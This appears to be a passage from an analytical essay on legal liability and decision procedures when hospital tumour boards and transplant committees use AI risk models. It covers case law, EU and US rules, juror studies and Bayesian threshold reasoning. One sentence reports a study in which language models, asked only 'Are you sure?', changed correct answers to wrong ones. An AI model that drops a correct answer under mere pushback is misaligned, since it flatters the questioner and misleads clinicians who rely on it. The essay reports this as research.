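In a few situations, a committee's approval directly affects legal liability. The best known example comes from the New Jersey Supreme Court's 1976 decision about Karen Ann Quinlan, which also led American hospitals to set up ethics committees. Quinlan was a young woman in a persistent vegetative state. Her father wanted the hospital to switch off her ventilator, but her doctors refused.

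The court allowed doctors to withdraw the ventilator if her guardian and family agreed, the responsible doctors concluded that she had no reasonable possibility of returning to a "cognitive, sapient state", and the hospital's ethics committee or a similar body agreed with that prognosis. No participant, including the hospital, would then be civilly or criminally liable for the withdrawal. The committee's job was mostly to confirm a medical prediction, which makes the case relevant to AI despite its age.

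The Texas Advance Directives Act of 1999 deals with the opposite conflict, in which a patient or family wants life-sustaining treatment that the doctor considers inappropriate. An ethics or medical committee that excludes the doctor reviews the refusal. If the committee sides with the doctor, the hospital must continue treatment for a fixed period while it helps the family look for another hospital that will take the patient. When the period ends, the hospital may stop treatment. Amendments that took effect in September 2023 extended the period from 10 days to 25 and gave families more notice of the committee meeting. Doctors and hospitals who follow the procedure are immune from civil and criminal liability and from professional discipline.

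A legislature could copy either arrangement for AI, for example by making board members immune if they followed set steps to review an AI output before acting on it. *Quinlan* gives this idea little support, because the court removed liability for something the family wanted, once the family, the doctors and the committee all agreed on one narrow medical question. An ordinary treatment decision involves several questions, and a patient who sues over it is complaining about an error he never agreed to. If the board were immune, he would be left to pursue the software developer, who may have a good defence.

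The Texas Act is a closer fit for a transplant committee that turns a patient down partly because of an AI score, since both involve an institution refusing someone who wants treatment. Critics object that the Act's review committee usually consists of the hospital's own people, who then rule on a dispute involving the hospital. The Act also grants immunity for following the procedure, whether or not the decision is right, so a committee could complete every step, defer to a bad score and still be immune. The provisions that protect the family are worth copying, namely notice of the meeting and time to find a second hospital. A transplant programme could offer its patients both without asking for immunity.

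### Following or rejecting the output

The board might use a model that estimates the man's chance of dying from lung surgery. The estimate counts as right here if about the predicted share of patients like him die. It can't be right or wrong about him alone in the way a diagnosis can, because he will either die or survive.

| | The estimate was right | The estimate was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The board followed it** | The model gives 5%. He has surgery and dies. There is probably no liability if he knew the risk. | The model gives 20%, but the real figure is 5%. He has radiotherapy and the cancer returns. Members are liable if competent colleagues would have caught the error. |
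| **The board rejected it** | The model gives 20%. The board recommends surgery anyway and he dies. Members need a good reason for having rejected the estimate. | The model gives 20%, but the real figure is 5%. He has surgery and recovers. There is no injury and so no claim. |

Among patients whose risk of death is soundly estimated at 5%, about one in twenty will die. Negligence depends on whether a patient's care was competent, so such a death does not by itself establish a breach.

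If the board follows a wrong estimate, the rule that each member answers for her own field is awkward to apply. The surgeon and the anaesthetist know about operative risk, so a court would probably expect one of them to notice that 20% looked far too high. But the error may come from the data the developer used to build the model, or from a garbled input, and this may fall outside every member's field, since boards rarely include a statistician. A clear error could then harm a patient even though every member met the standard of her own profession.

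The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, worries about a similar case. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports the AMA's example of a system that makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, which the physician may be unable to check. Legal and medical experts also described a worse possibility, in which software wrongly rates the severity of a case and the attending doctor never finds out. A tumour board whose agenda depends on such software could hardly breach its duty to a patient it has never heard of, but the hospital that chose the software might be in breach of its own duty.

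Even if the man proves a breach, he has to prove causation. This usually means showing that surgery would probably have prevented his cancer from returning. Radiotherapy cures many small lung tumours and surgery fails to cure some, so he could lose on causation after winning on every other point.

The board that rejects a sound estimate of 20% is in the most difficult legal position, because the patient's lawyer can point to a dated warning on the hospital's own computer. Rejecting the estimate wasn't necessarily negligent, since the surgeon may have examined the man and found him much fitter than his records suggested. But she needs to have said so at the time. She also needs to have told him about the estimate, or at least the risk it indicated, because British doctors must disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would think significant. If she told him only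 that he was fit enough, he could argue that he would have chosen radiotherapy had he known about the 20%, even if the decision to operate was competent.

The legal risk of rejecting an algorithm's output will depend on whether using AI becomes part of the standard of care. Studdert describes a reversal with many new treatments, in which doctors at first run a greater legal risk by adopting them and later by failing to adopt them. He was writing about boards, but the same could happen with algorithms. Leivaditis and colleagues already argue that a surgeon who repeatedly ignores a strongly validated system without a defensible reason may be acting as irresponsibly as one who follows it uncritically, though this is an ethical claim that doesn't bind courts. In heart surgery at least, the reversal still seems distant. Leivaditis and colleagues describe a study of 227,087 British patients in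 which machine-learning models predicted deaths better than an established risk score, but the investigators judged the clinical effect to be modest.

If the board rejects a wrong estimate and the man recovers, nobody sues. But he might be the one in twenty who dies, and his family would then find the same dated warning. The board would have to show that the warning was false, which is hard unless someone has tested the model on similar patients.

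*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 article by the law professors Price, Gerke and Cohen, analyzes similar cases for a single doctor. It also varies whether the AI recommends standard care or something unusual. In their analysis, a doctor who provides standard care is mostly safe from liability, even if the AI correctly advised something else and the patient is harmed. The safest way for a doctor to use AI is therefore to confirm what they would have done anyway. This is a poor incentive, since patients gain the most from an algorithm when it is right and standard practice is wrong. A board may be slightly better placed than a single doctor to act on unusual advice, because it can show that several specialists considered the advice and found it sound.

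A board also has less excuse for missing errors. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a set of slides on an American malpractice insurer's website, lists the opportunity to catch a mistake as a factor in legal risk, which depends partly on how urgent the decision is. An emergency doctor may have only seconds, while a tumour board usually has days between the referral and the meeting when someone could check a strange number.

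### What jurors make of it

Most claims settle before trial, but lawyers base settlements on what they think a jury would do. Experiments with mock jurors suggest that jurors don't punish doctors simply for using AI.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave 2,000 American adults a story about a doctor who receives treatment advice from an AI system. The AI advised either standard or nonstandard care, the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed in every version. When the AI advised standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably if she accepted it. When it advised nonstandard care, rejecting it in favour of standard care gave her no similar protection. Participants apparently considered the AI's advice as well as ordinary medical practice, which makes their judgments less predictable than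 the legal analysis by Price and colleagues would suggest.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked participants to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. For the brain bleed, 50% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had also missed it, compared with about 73% when the AI had found it and the radiologist had overruled the AI. The difference for lung cancer was smaller but in the same direction. Participants were more lenient toward the radiologist when they learned how often the software raised false alarms, so a board that rejects an output should probably record the model's error rates alongside its reasons.

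These participants read short written stories and did not deliberate with other jurors or hear expert witnesses. The stories were also about single doctors, so the experiments don't show whether jurors would be more forgiving of ten specialists who discussed a case together, or less forgiving because ten people had ignored a warning.

A survey by Khullar and colleagues (2021), *Public vs physician views of liability for artificial intelligence in health care*, found that 66.0% of the American public and 57.3% of physicians thought the physician should be liable for an error in care that involved AI. Physicians were more likely than the public to say the developer should be liable. These opinions are only indirect evidence of how a jury would decide, because a judge would tell jurors to consider whether the doctor was careless.

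### The hospital and the developer

A hospital can be liable in two ways. It is normally liable for its employees' negligence, so the health service would usually pay a claim over a British board's advice, whichever member made the mistake. American doctors are often independent contractors with their own insurance, so working out who said what is more important there. A hospital can also be negligent itself, for instance by buying a model that it never tested on its own patients. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026), an article by a technology company, cites the Epic Sepsis Model, which missed 67% of patients with sepsis in an external validation. The US Food and Drug Administration had not cleared the model, so hospitals had only their own checks to rely on.

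How a hospital organises work can matter as much as which software it chooses. *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) describes a hypothetical clinic that buys a system for detecting sepsis or planning cancer treatment. Because the system is fast and research shows that it outperforms humans, the clinic tells its physicians to check outputs instead of assessing patients fully, and it gives them more patients. The physicians soon approve every output. If a patient is harmed, the physician who approved the output is the obvious defendant, although the clinic made proper checking impossible. Giorgetti and colleagues borrow the term "liability sponge" for a human who takes the legal blame in such cases. It is the legal counterpart of Elish's moral crumple zone. A ten-member board with two minutes for each of forty cases could end up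 in the same position.

Courts can divide liability among several parties, but a doctor may still be liable for more than their share. Suppose a court awards an injured patient £100,000 and finds the developer 50% responsible, the hospital 30% and the surgeon 20%. Where liability is joint and several, the patient can collect the whole sum from any of them. If the developer has gone bankrupt, the hospital and the surgeon's insurer have to cover its £50,000. Not every jurisdiction follows this rule, and many American states restrict it.

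Developers can also protect themselves by contract. In an Alabama wrongful-death case that Bettelheim describes, the developer of a tool that screened for heart abnormalities escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. IBM defended Watson for Oncology in a similar way, but here the defence succeeded in court. It may not succeed everywhere. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. Hospitals can also negotiate before signing. The NSO slides describe a buyer's market and recommend bargaining for information to monitor the tool, adequate insurance held by the developer, and indemnification, a promise to cover the hospital's losses if a patient sues.

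### European rules

The European Union has made it easier to claim against developers. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly treats software as a product and applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. A patient who sues under it must prove that the product was defective and that the defect injured them, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, as long as the patient shows that they are likely. Manufacturers can also be liable for faulty updates under their control.

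The directive would help the man whose risk estimate a software update had garbled, because he could claim against the developer without proving that anyone on the board made a mistake. He would still have to show that surgery would have cured him. The directive would help him less if the software worked as designed and the board misread it. Each country's own law still governs claims against doctors and hospitals for carelessness. But a hospital that builds a model for its own use, or substantially changes one it has bought, could count as a manufacturer under the directive.

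The EU's AI Act is a safety law and doesn't provide for compensation, but Giorgetti and colleagues expect it to influence who pays. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, so that humans can oversee them. The more of the task a human performs, the more responsibility they are likely to bear if it goes wrong. Giorgetti and colleagues point out that Article 14 doesn't explain in detail how to make oversight effective, and they fear the requirement could become a formality used mainly to identify someone to blame.

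Under Article 26, as Cognizant summarises it, hospitals must follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. They must also assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. The Act requires these to be individuals, so a hospital probably can't comply by assigning oversight to "the tumour board". It would have to name particular members and make sure that they could overrule the system. Because a cancer may take years to return, a hospital that wants to defend its board should keep the logs for longer than six months.

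These duties are not yet in force. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. A European patient will therefore be able to use the new product liability rules against the developer of a board's software more than a year and a half before the hospital has any duty under Article 26 to oversee that software.

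### What American doctors are asking for

On 13 October 2026, the AMA published a framework for AI agents that perform clinical functions. According to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, how far providers hold someone accountable should depend on what that person had the power to decide, what they controlled, what they knew about the risks and whether they could have stopped the harm. The framework isn't binding, but these criteria suit boards quite well. In the case of the garbled estimate, the developer controlled the update, the hospital could have retested the model, and the board had the authority to decide but no way to see the fault. Most of the accountability would therefore fall on the developer and the hospital.

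A separate framework on liability followed at the end of the month. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the framework gives physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI distinct responsibilities, arguing that physicians shouldn't have to protect patients from harms whose causes they don't control. According to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026), the framework also targets the indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts.

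In November the AMA called for federal and state laws that would protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. The laws would also require AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose how well their products perform. If a hospital or insurer requires the use of a particular product and it causes harm, the AMA wants that organisation to be responsible. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the policy would also protect physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or do not follow its recommendation.

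The AMA represents physicians, and its proposals would, unsurprisingly, move liability away from them. Part of the case for this is strong, because a developer knows more about its model's failures than any board does, and a hospital that makes a tool compulsory takes the choice away from its staff. Protecting physicians who reject AI advice might also encourage board members to voice doubts about an output.

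But the two protections together could leave some patients with no one to claim against. When the board rejects a sound estimate of 20% and the man dies, the developer is not at fault, because its product worked. If the law also shields the doctors for declining the advice, his family's claim may depend on whether a court can still examine the decision to operate as an ordinary medical decision. A statute should expressly allow this. Rejecting an algorithm would then not in itself be evidence of negligence, but the surgeon would still have to show that she had competent reasons for thinking he would survive.

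## How can a board weigh an algorithm's output without being bound by it?

A board needs a good reason to reject a sound estimate or accept a bad one, so it has to give an AI output some weight without letting it settle the case. *Beyond EuroSCORE II* (Hassan and Zarif, 2026) takes the usual position that the outputs of risk models in heart surgery should be "advisory rather than determinative". Few doctors would disagree, but the phrase doesn't specify how board members should use an output when they discuss a case.

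A board can split the decision into two questions: how likely a treatment is to help, and how high that likelihood must be to justify using it. An AI output can be good evidence on the first question. It is not evidence on the second, which depends on what the patient could gain or lose and how much they care about each.

### What a positive result is worth

In the earlier example, a board has to decide whether to give a 74-year-old man chemotherapy after his lung operation. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that chemotherapy helps him only if some cancer cells remain in his body. (All the numbers here are invented.) From the tumour's stage and the pathologist's report, the board puts the chance of remaining cancer at 30%. The model that analyses the removed tissue then gives a positive result.

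The developer reports a sensitivity of 85%, which means that the model gives a positive result for 85% of the patients who do have remaining cancer. It also reports a specificity of 90%, which means that the model gives a negative result for 90% of those who don't. Out of 1,000 patients like this man, 300 would have remaining cancer, and the model would correctly flag 255 of them. It would also wrongly flag 70 of the other 700. So 255 of the 325 patients with a positive result, or about 78%, really have remaining cancer. Written as a formula, this is Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

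(0.30 × 0.85) / (0.30 × 0.85 + 0.70 × 0.10) ≈ 0.78

But the 90% specificity is an average over everyone in the developer's study. Perhaps years of lung disease have scarred this man's tissue, and such scarring lowers the model's specificity to 70%. The model would then wrongly flag 210 of the 700 patients without remaining cancer. A positive result would mean a 55% chance that cancer remains (255 out of 465), although the screen would look exactly the same.

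The board's starting estimate also matters. If it had put the chance at 5%, a positive result would raise it to only 31%, even using the developer's specificity figure. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, notes that even well-trained professionals can overlook this and read too much into a positive test for a rare condition.

The calculation also assumes that the output tells the board something new. If the pathologist's report already relied on the tissue features the model detects, the board would be counting the same evidence twice. Double counting can also happen when a model gives a probability instead of a positive or negative result, because that probability normally includes the patient's starting risk already. The board should then ask what its members know about the man that the model's inputs left out, and whether this raises or lowers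 the probability, without factoring in its own 30% starting risk again.

No board could justify its 30% estimate to the nearest percentage point, and most will never work through this on paper. But even with rough figures, members can see that they most need to find out how the model performs in patients like this one.

### How likely is likely enough?

Let B be the benefit of chemotherapy to a patient who has remaining cancer, and H the harm to a patient who doesn't. If the probability of remaining cancer is p, the expected benefit is p × B and the expected harm is (1 − p) × H. The two are equal when p = H / (H + B). Above that threshold, treatment does more good than harm on average.

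The 74-year-old would put up with a lot for a chance of a few more years, so he considers the possible benefit three times as important as the harm. His threshold is 1 / (1 + 3), or 25%. Another man with the same tumour cares for his disabled wife and dreads months of sickness, so for him the harm outweighs the benefit by three to two. His threshold is 3 / (3 + 2), or 60%.

| Evidence | Chance of remaining cancer | The 74-year-old (threshold 25%) | The carer (threshold 60%) |
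|---|---|---|---|
| Before the output | 30% | Treat | Don't treat |
| Positive result, specificity 90% | 78% | Treat | Treat |
| Positive result, specificity 70% | 55% | Treat | Don't treat |
| Negative result, either specificity | 7–8% | Don't treat | Don't treat |

At 55%, the 74-year-old should have chemotherapy and the carer should not, although the model gave both the same result. The table also shows that a positive result doesn't change the 74-year-old's treatment, because he was above his threshold before anyone ran the model. Only a negative result could have changed it. The carer's treatment depends on whether the specificity is 90% or 70%, so a board with forty cases to get through should spend its time checking the model in the carer's case.

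Doctors have a lot to contribute to setting the threshold because they know how often chemotherapy damages a weak heart. But only the patient can say how much another year is worth to him. Since he won't be at the meeting, the host has to ask him beforehand.

A system that recommends a treatment has a built-in threshold that the patient didn't choose. Leivaditis and colleagues describe how a risk score can similarly become an unspoken veto. A patient whom the model labels "high risk" becomes "not a candidate" for surgery, although nobody has compared the risk of surgery with the risk of leaving him untreated. On a transplant committee, the patient's own threshold can't settle the matter either, because an organ given to him can't go to anyone else. The committee has to choose a minimum chance of success and defend it as a judgment about fairness, which no model can supply.

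### The Ethical Heart Team Framework

Leivaditis and colleagues propose the Ethical Heart Team Framework, in which a team takes an algorithm's output through four "gates" before acting on it. How strict the team should be depends on how hard the decision is to reverse and on the output's decision influence. This influence is high when the output settles whether a patient is eligible, when doctors routinely defer to the system, or when the hospital's procedures make it hard to depart from the output.

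In one worked example, a patient with advanced heart failure needs a transplant, and a model predicts a high risk that he will die after the operation.

The team first checks whether anyone has validated the model on patients like the one under review, and whether the developers meant it for choosing transplant candidates. If either answer is no, the output should count for less and the team should look for other evidence.

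*Comparison of machine learning techniques in prediction of mortality following cardiac surgery* (Sinha, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows why this matters even for a good model. The study covered 227,087 British heart surgery patients, of whom 6,258 died. The researchers trained several machine-learning models on operations from 2012 to 2016, tested them on operations from 2017 to 2019, and compared them with EuroSCORE II, the standard European risk score. All the models used the same 18 facts about each patient. The comparison used the AUC, which is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The best model scored 0.834, modestly above the 0.818 for EuroSCORE II. For a team that uses a 25% risk of death as its threshold, the researchers put the net benefit,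 which weighs correct warnings against false alarms, at 24 per 10,000 patients.

These averages don't show how markedly the match between predicted and actual deaths varied between hospitals. Switching models within a hospital changed little, which suggests that all the models lacked information about local patients or practice. For patients who had bypass surgery and a mitral valve operation together, the best model underestimated the risk and the old score was more accurate. Sinha and colleagues also excluded transplants, so the team in the example should not use their model.

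*A machine learning algorithm-based risk prediction score for in-hospital/30-day mortality* describes a later model, built on British data from the same years, that used 23 variables and reached an AUC of 0.846. The model still needs testing on new patients elsewhere. Passing the applicability gate once isn't enough either, because every model in *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction* got worse over time on at least three of five measures. Hassan and Zarif recommend running a new model silently at first, so that the hospital can compare its predictions with local patients' outcomes before any doctor sees the predictions.

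The team next needs what Leivaditis and colleagues call epistemic sufficiency, which means knowing enough about the output to rely on it. The team should know how uncertain the prediction is, where the model tends to fail, and which facts about the patient account for the high score, but it doesn't need a full account of how the model works. If the score comes mainly from a kidney problem that doctors have since treated, the team can discount it. Berz describes a useful screen, which might show a figure such as a malignancy risk of 0.72 alongside the features behind the estimate, a range of uncertainty, and a warning if the patient is unlike those in the training data.

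At the equity gate, the team considers whether the model is less accurate for people like this patient and what the consequences would be. Leivaditis and colleagues cite a study in which algorithms for predicting heart disease missed it significantly more often in women than in men in 13 of 16 experiments on one dataset. They also cite a review of 15 studies of AI predictions after heart or lung transplants. White North Americans predominated in these studies, most of which had a high risk of bias. Even a modest inaccuracy becomes a serious injustice if the score controls access to an organ. Leivaditis and colleagues would forbid using a model as an automatic cut-off when nobody knows how it performs in the patient's group.

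The last gate is deliberation, in which the team considers the prediction alongside its own assessment, the alternatives to a transplant and the patient's goals, then accepts, modifies or rejects the prediction. If the decision differs materially from the system's recommendation, the team records why.

Applicability, epistemic sufficiency and much of equity concern how far an output should move the probability, while the threshold is considered during deliberation. The framework doesn't specify how far, however. "Count for less" could mean reading 78% as 70% or ignoring the output altogether, and only figures for similar patients can show which is right.

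Nobody has yet tested the framework. Leivaditis and colleagues call it conceptual and want heart teams to try it in prospective studies. Lack of time may be the main obstacle, but the tool review committee could do most of the checking once for each model and give the board a short list of the types of patients for whom the output is unreliable. The board would then only have to check whether its patient fits one of those types.

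### When should members see the output?

Board members can weigh an algorithm's output properly only if they have something to compare it with. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, therefore propose that a physician reach her own diagnosis before she consults the system. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, Kempt and Nagel (2021) note that a physician who sees the machine's diagnosis first can work backwards and fit her own to it. One of their remedies is software that only responds to a diagnosis she has already made.

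*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* studied clinicians who saw several kinds of AI information while deciding whether to give a patient fluids or drugs that raise blood pressure. When they agreed with the AI, it was most often because they already had a plan, and the match made them more confident. Less often, a clinician who had no plan yet adopted the AI's. These are the reactions of individuals, so they can't settle how a board would behave, but they suggest that showing members the output before they have formed a judgment can lead them to adopt it instead of using it to test a judgment of their own.

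Before seeing the algorithm's output, each board member could privately write down how likely the treatment is to help and what they would recommend. The chair would then show the output and ask who had changed their mind, and why. Writing down both answers makes it easier to tell whether a member learned something about the risk or simply deferred to the algorithm. It would also commit junior members to a view before the senior surgeon speaks.

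This doesn't work for an output that has already shaped the case. If a language model wrote the summary that everyone read before the meeting, the members' separate opinions all start from the same text, so the host needs to check the summary against the record first. Private notes from ten people on each of forty patients would also take more time than most boards have. A board could reserve them for patients like the carer, for whom the output might change the treatment.

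### What to do about a disagreement

Kempt and Nagel's main proposal is a "rule of disagreement". If an AI system's diagnosis contradicts the physician's, she has to get a second opinion from another physician. If the system's diagnosis matches hers, she need not do anything more.

The rule is based on a point Smith and colleagues also make, that a doctor can argue with a colleague but not with an opaque system. If she disagrees with the system, she must justify rejecting a conclusion she can't examine. Kempt and Nagel compare her to a doctor who consults a colleague with an excellent record. The colleague disagrees with her but dies before they can discuss the case. They think she shouldn't simply adopt the dead colleague's diagnosis, since he can no longer take responsibility for it.

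They were writing before chatbots became common. A current language model will produce reasons on request and may change its answer if a doctor objects, but this is a poor substitute for an argument with a colleague. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* describes a test in which investigators asked ten language models "Are you sure?" without adding clinical information. The models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

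Kempt and Nagel thought their rule could also serve as a check on a "diagnostic council", their term for something close to a tumour board, though they doubted that such councils would use AI in the foreseeable future. A board would have to get its second opinion from outside, because its members have all heard the discussion already. Ideally, the opinion would come from a specialist at another hospital who doesn't know what either the board or the model concluded.

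Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, criticise the rule with an invented case. A 75-year-old with a history of bleeding has a small blood clot in the lung. The system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but an experienced doctor prefers to monitor the patient without treatment. Calling in another doctor takes time that the patient may not have, and the second doctor might suggest a third option. The first doctor could also learn from the disagreement and choose a short course of blood thinners, which neither she nor the system had proposed.

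Their more serious objection is that the rule treats agreement as safe. If a doctor and a system make the same mistake, their agreement only makes the doctor more confident in it. Jongsma and Sand had already made this point in *Agree to disagree*, their reply to Kempt and Nagel.

A rule that requires a second opinion whenever the board and the model disagree sends more of the board's errors for review if the two make different mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that each is wrong about 10 patients in every 100 on a yes-or-no question. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about only one patient on average, and the board's other nine errors will get a second opinion. But a model that learned from doctors' past decisions may repeat doctors' mistakes. If both are wrong about the same five patients, half of the board's errors will go unreviewed. A hospital could guard against this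 by also getting second opinions on a random sample of the cases in which the board and the model agree.

Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard protocol could suit every disagreement, because disagreements can concern the evidence, the weighing of risks, or what the patient values. They are right that these need different responses, but a board still needs initial steps to follow. *A Relational Framework* recommends checking the inputs, the evidence, any missing information and the system's intended use, then seeking another method or a second opinion when the stakes justify it.

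It makes sense for a board to check the model's inputs first, then its risk estimate, then the threshold for treatment. Someone may find a garbled laboratory value within a minute, making an outside specialist unnecessary. If the inputs are correct and the board still disagrees with the model's risk estimate, an outside opinion is worth having. If everyone accepts the estimate and disagrees only about treatment, the dispute is over how much risk justifies treatment, and the patient is the person to ask.

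Pan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, would reserve second reviews for the more dangerous cases. Their triggers include severe or irreversible harm, substantial uncertainty, a conflict with the clinician's judgment, and urgency. But urgent patients are least able to wait, so a board could arrange in advance for an outside specialist to be on call.

### Writing down agreement as well as departures

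Leivaditis and colleagues require a written reason only when a decision departs materially from the system's recommendation. This looks sensible, since a patient's lawyer will ask about departures, but it also makes agreement the easier choice. A board that disagrees with the output has to write a justification that somebody may later read out in court. In a doubtful case at the end of a long meeting, that might tip the decision toward agreement.

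This prediction is based on incentives, and no experiment on boards supports it. But it is consistent with the Australian survey of cancer meetings, in which most doctors who had disagreed with an important decision did not formally dissent, even though no software was involved.

Recording reasons only when the board departs from the algorithm's output also leaves the most worrying cases unexplained. If the board follows a bad output, an investigator can't tell from the record whether the members checked it before accepting it.

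Berz argues for a record of how the doctor accepted, modified or set aside the output, so that agreement needs an explanation too. Whether or not it follows the output, a board could record what its members thought before they saw it, whether it suited this patient, and what it changed. Two or three lines would usually be enough, and departing from the output would then take hardly more work than following it.

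People tend to give stock answers on any form. Pan and colleagues suggest free-text fields for clinical details instead of a general confirmation, and they want hospitals to monitor how often clinicians override a system. A good model should rarely need overriding, so a low rate isn't a bad sign in itself. But if a board has followed a model in 500 consecutive cases, someone should find out whether the members are still checking its output.

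### What a court and a regulator require

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court had to decide how much weight a judge could give to a risk score. The judge who sentenced Eric Loomis had seen a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process, partly because the company kept its method secret and he couldn't challenge the score's accuracy.

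The court allowed the score but limited its use. A judge may not rely on it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It may help a judge determine whether an offender could safely remain in the community, but it may not be the deciding factor, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports that contain a score must also carry written warnings, including that the method is a trade secret, that the scores rely on data about groups, that some studies have questioned whether the program rates minority offenders unfairly, and that nobody had yet validated the program on Wisconsin's population.

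The warnings address many of the same problems as the gates for applicability, epistemic sufficiency and equity, and like the gates, they don't show how much to discount an output. A judge who reads that a score may be unfair to minority offenders still doesn't know whether to treat "high risk" as "medium risk". A board can weigh an output much better if it knows the model's specificity in patients like the one under discussion.

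Copying the requirement of independent reasons would cause a board more trouble. The judge said he would have given Loomis the same sentence without the score, and if so, the score made no difference. In the chemotherapy example, the carer's treatment should depend on the output, because he should have chemotherapy at 78% but not at 30%. A rule that an output may never change the decision would make even an excellent model useless.

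For a board, "relevant but not conclusive" has to mean that the members can say what would have led them to decide differently. They might record that they recommended chemotherapy for the carer because the model's specificity is 90% in patients like him, and that they would not have recommended it at 70%.

Courts also have reason to be stricter than most boards, because a patient can refuse chemotherapy but a convicted man can't decline his sentence. A patient whom a transplant committee turns down is closer to Loomis's position, so there is a stronger case for requiring the committee to have reasons besides the score.

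The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance in 2026 on software that supports clinical decisions. Leivaditis and colleagues report that, for certain software the FDA doesn't regulate as a medical device, the guidance emphasises that health professionals should be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently and not rely primarily on the recommendation itself.

The test comes from a 2016 federal law and only helps determine which software is exempt from regulation as a device. Software that fails may have to meet the FDA's rules for devices, but it isn't illegal, so a board can lawfully use an opaque model that reads scans. Software that passes may reach the board without the FDA having examined its accuracy, on the assumption that doctors will check its recommendations themselves. A board with two minutes per patient may never have time to check them, even if it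 could in theory.

### The case for deferring to a better model

All these procedures assume that the board's own judgment adds something. If a validated model predicts better than the board does, overriding it will on average harm patients. Pozzi and colleagues reject a general policy of deference, but they cite Bjerring and Busch as defenders of the view that a doctor who takes evidence seriously should align her verdict with a superior system's. Bjerring and Busch hold this view even though they worry that it would conflict with patient-centred medicine.

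Much of the evidence favours statistical formulas over expert judgement. Psychologists have compared the two since Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) pooled 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and experts were substantially more accurate in only 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Experts did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview, which makes it less likely that the host's acquaintance with the patient will correct the model.

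Overrides have a poor record too, at least in the courts. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied American judges who could overrule an algorithm when deciding on bail. When they did, 10% of the judges outperformed the algorithm. The other 90% performed worse than it, and most of their overrides were no better than random.

Pozzi and colleagues observe that harm to patients from overruling a correct AI system seems largely under-researched. Their example of the danger comes from outside medicine. In 2015, staff at Alton Towers, a theme park in England, overruled a computerised safety system, and the rollercoaster crash that followed seriously injured five people.

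Meehl explained when an expert should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula, because it had no way to take the leg into account. But experts tend to treat too many cases as exceptions of this kind.

In another invented example, a model is right about 900 of 1,000 patients, and a board on its own is right about 850. They disagree about 150 patients, and the model is right about 100 of those. If the board overrides the model at every disagreement, 50 more patients get the wrong decision than if it had always deferred. Suppose instead that it overrides only when a member can name a fact missing from the model's inputs. This happens 40 times, and the board is right in 30 of them. It now gets 920 patients right, more than either the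 model or the board alone.

If errors in either direction are equally bad, a board's overrides are worthwhile only if more than half of them are correct. Hospitals will often struggle to check this. If a board overrules a model and advises a patient against surgery, for example, nobody learns whether he would have survived the operation.

Combining people and machines can work very well. Berz cites a Max Planck study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 realistic cases, in which groups of AI systems were more accurate than 85% of doctors. Groups that included both doctors and AI systems were more accurate still, because the two made different mistakes. The doctors gave their diagnoses separately and the investigators then combined the answers, which is a reason to have board members record a view before they see the output. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations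 of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone.

The argument for deferring to a model applies only where the model is better, and Berz points out that a model that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform this doctor with this patient. In the British data, the best model was better overall but worse for one combination of operations. The argument also covers only the probability. However well a model predicts who will have remaining cancer, it can't be more accurate than the carer about how much he dreads months of sickness.

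Berz denies that statistical superiority alone creates a legal duty to follow a system. In her view, a doctor needs a reasoned explanation for departing from an output only if the system was lawful and suitable for the patient, a body such as Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence had endorsed it, and the doctor could understand in clinical terms why it made the recommendation. The last condition is questionable because it would leave doctors free to ignore an opaque model with an excellent record, and their patients would be worse off.

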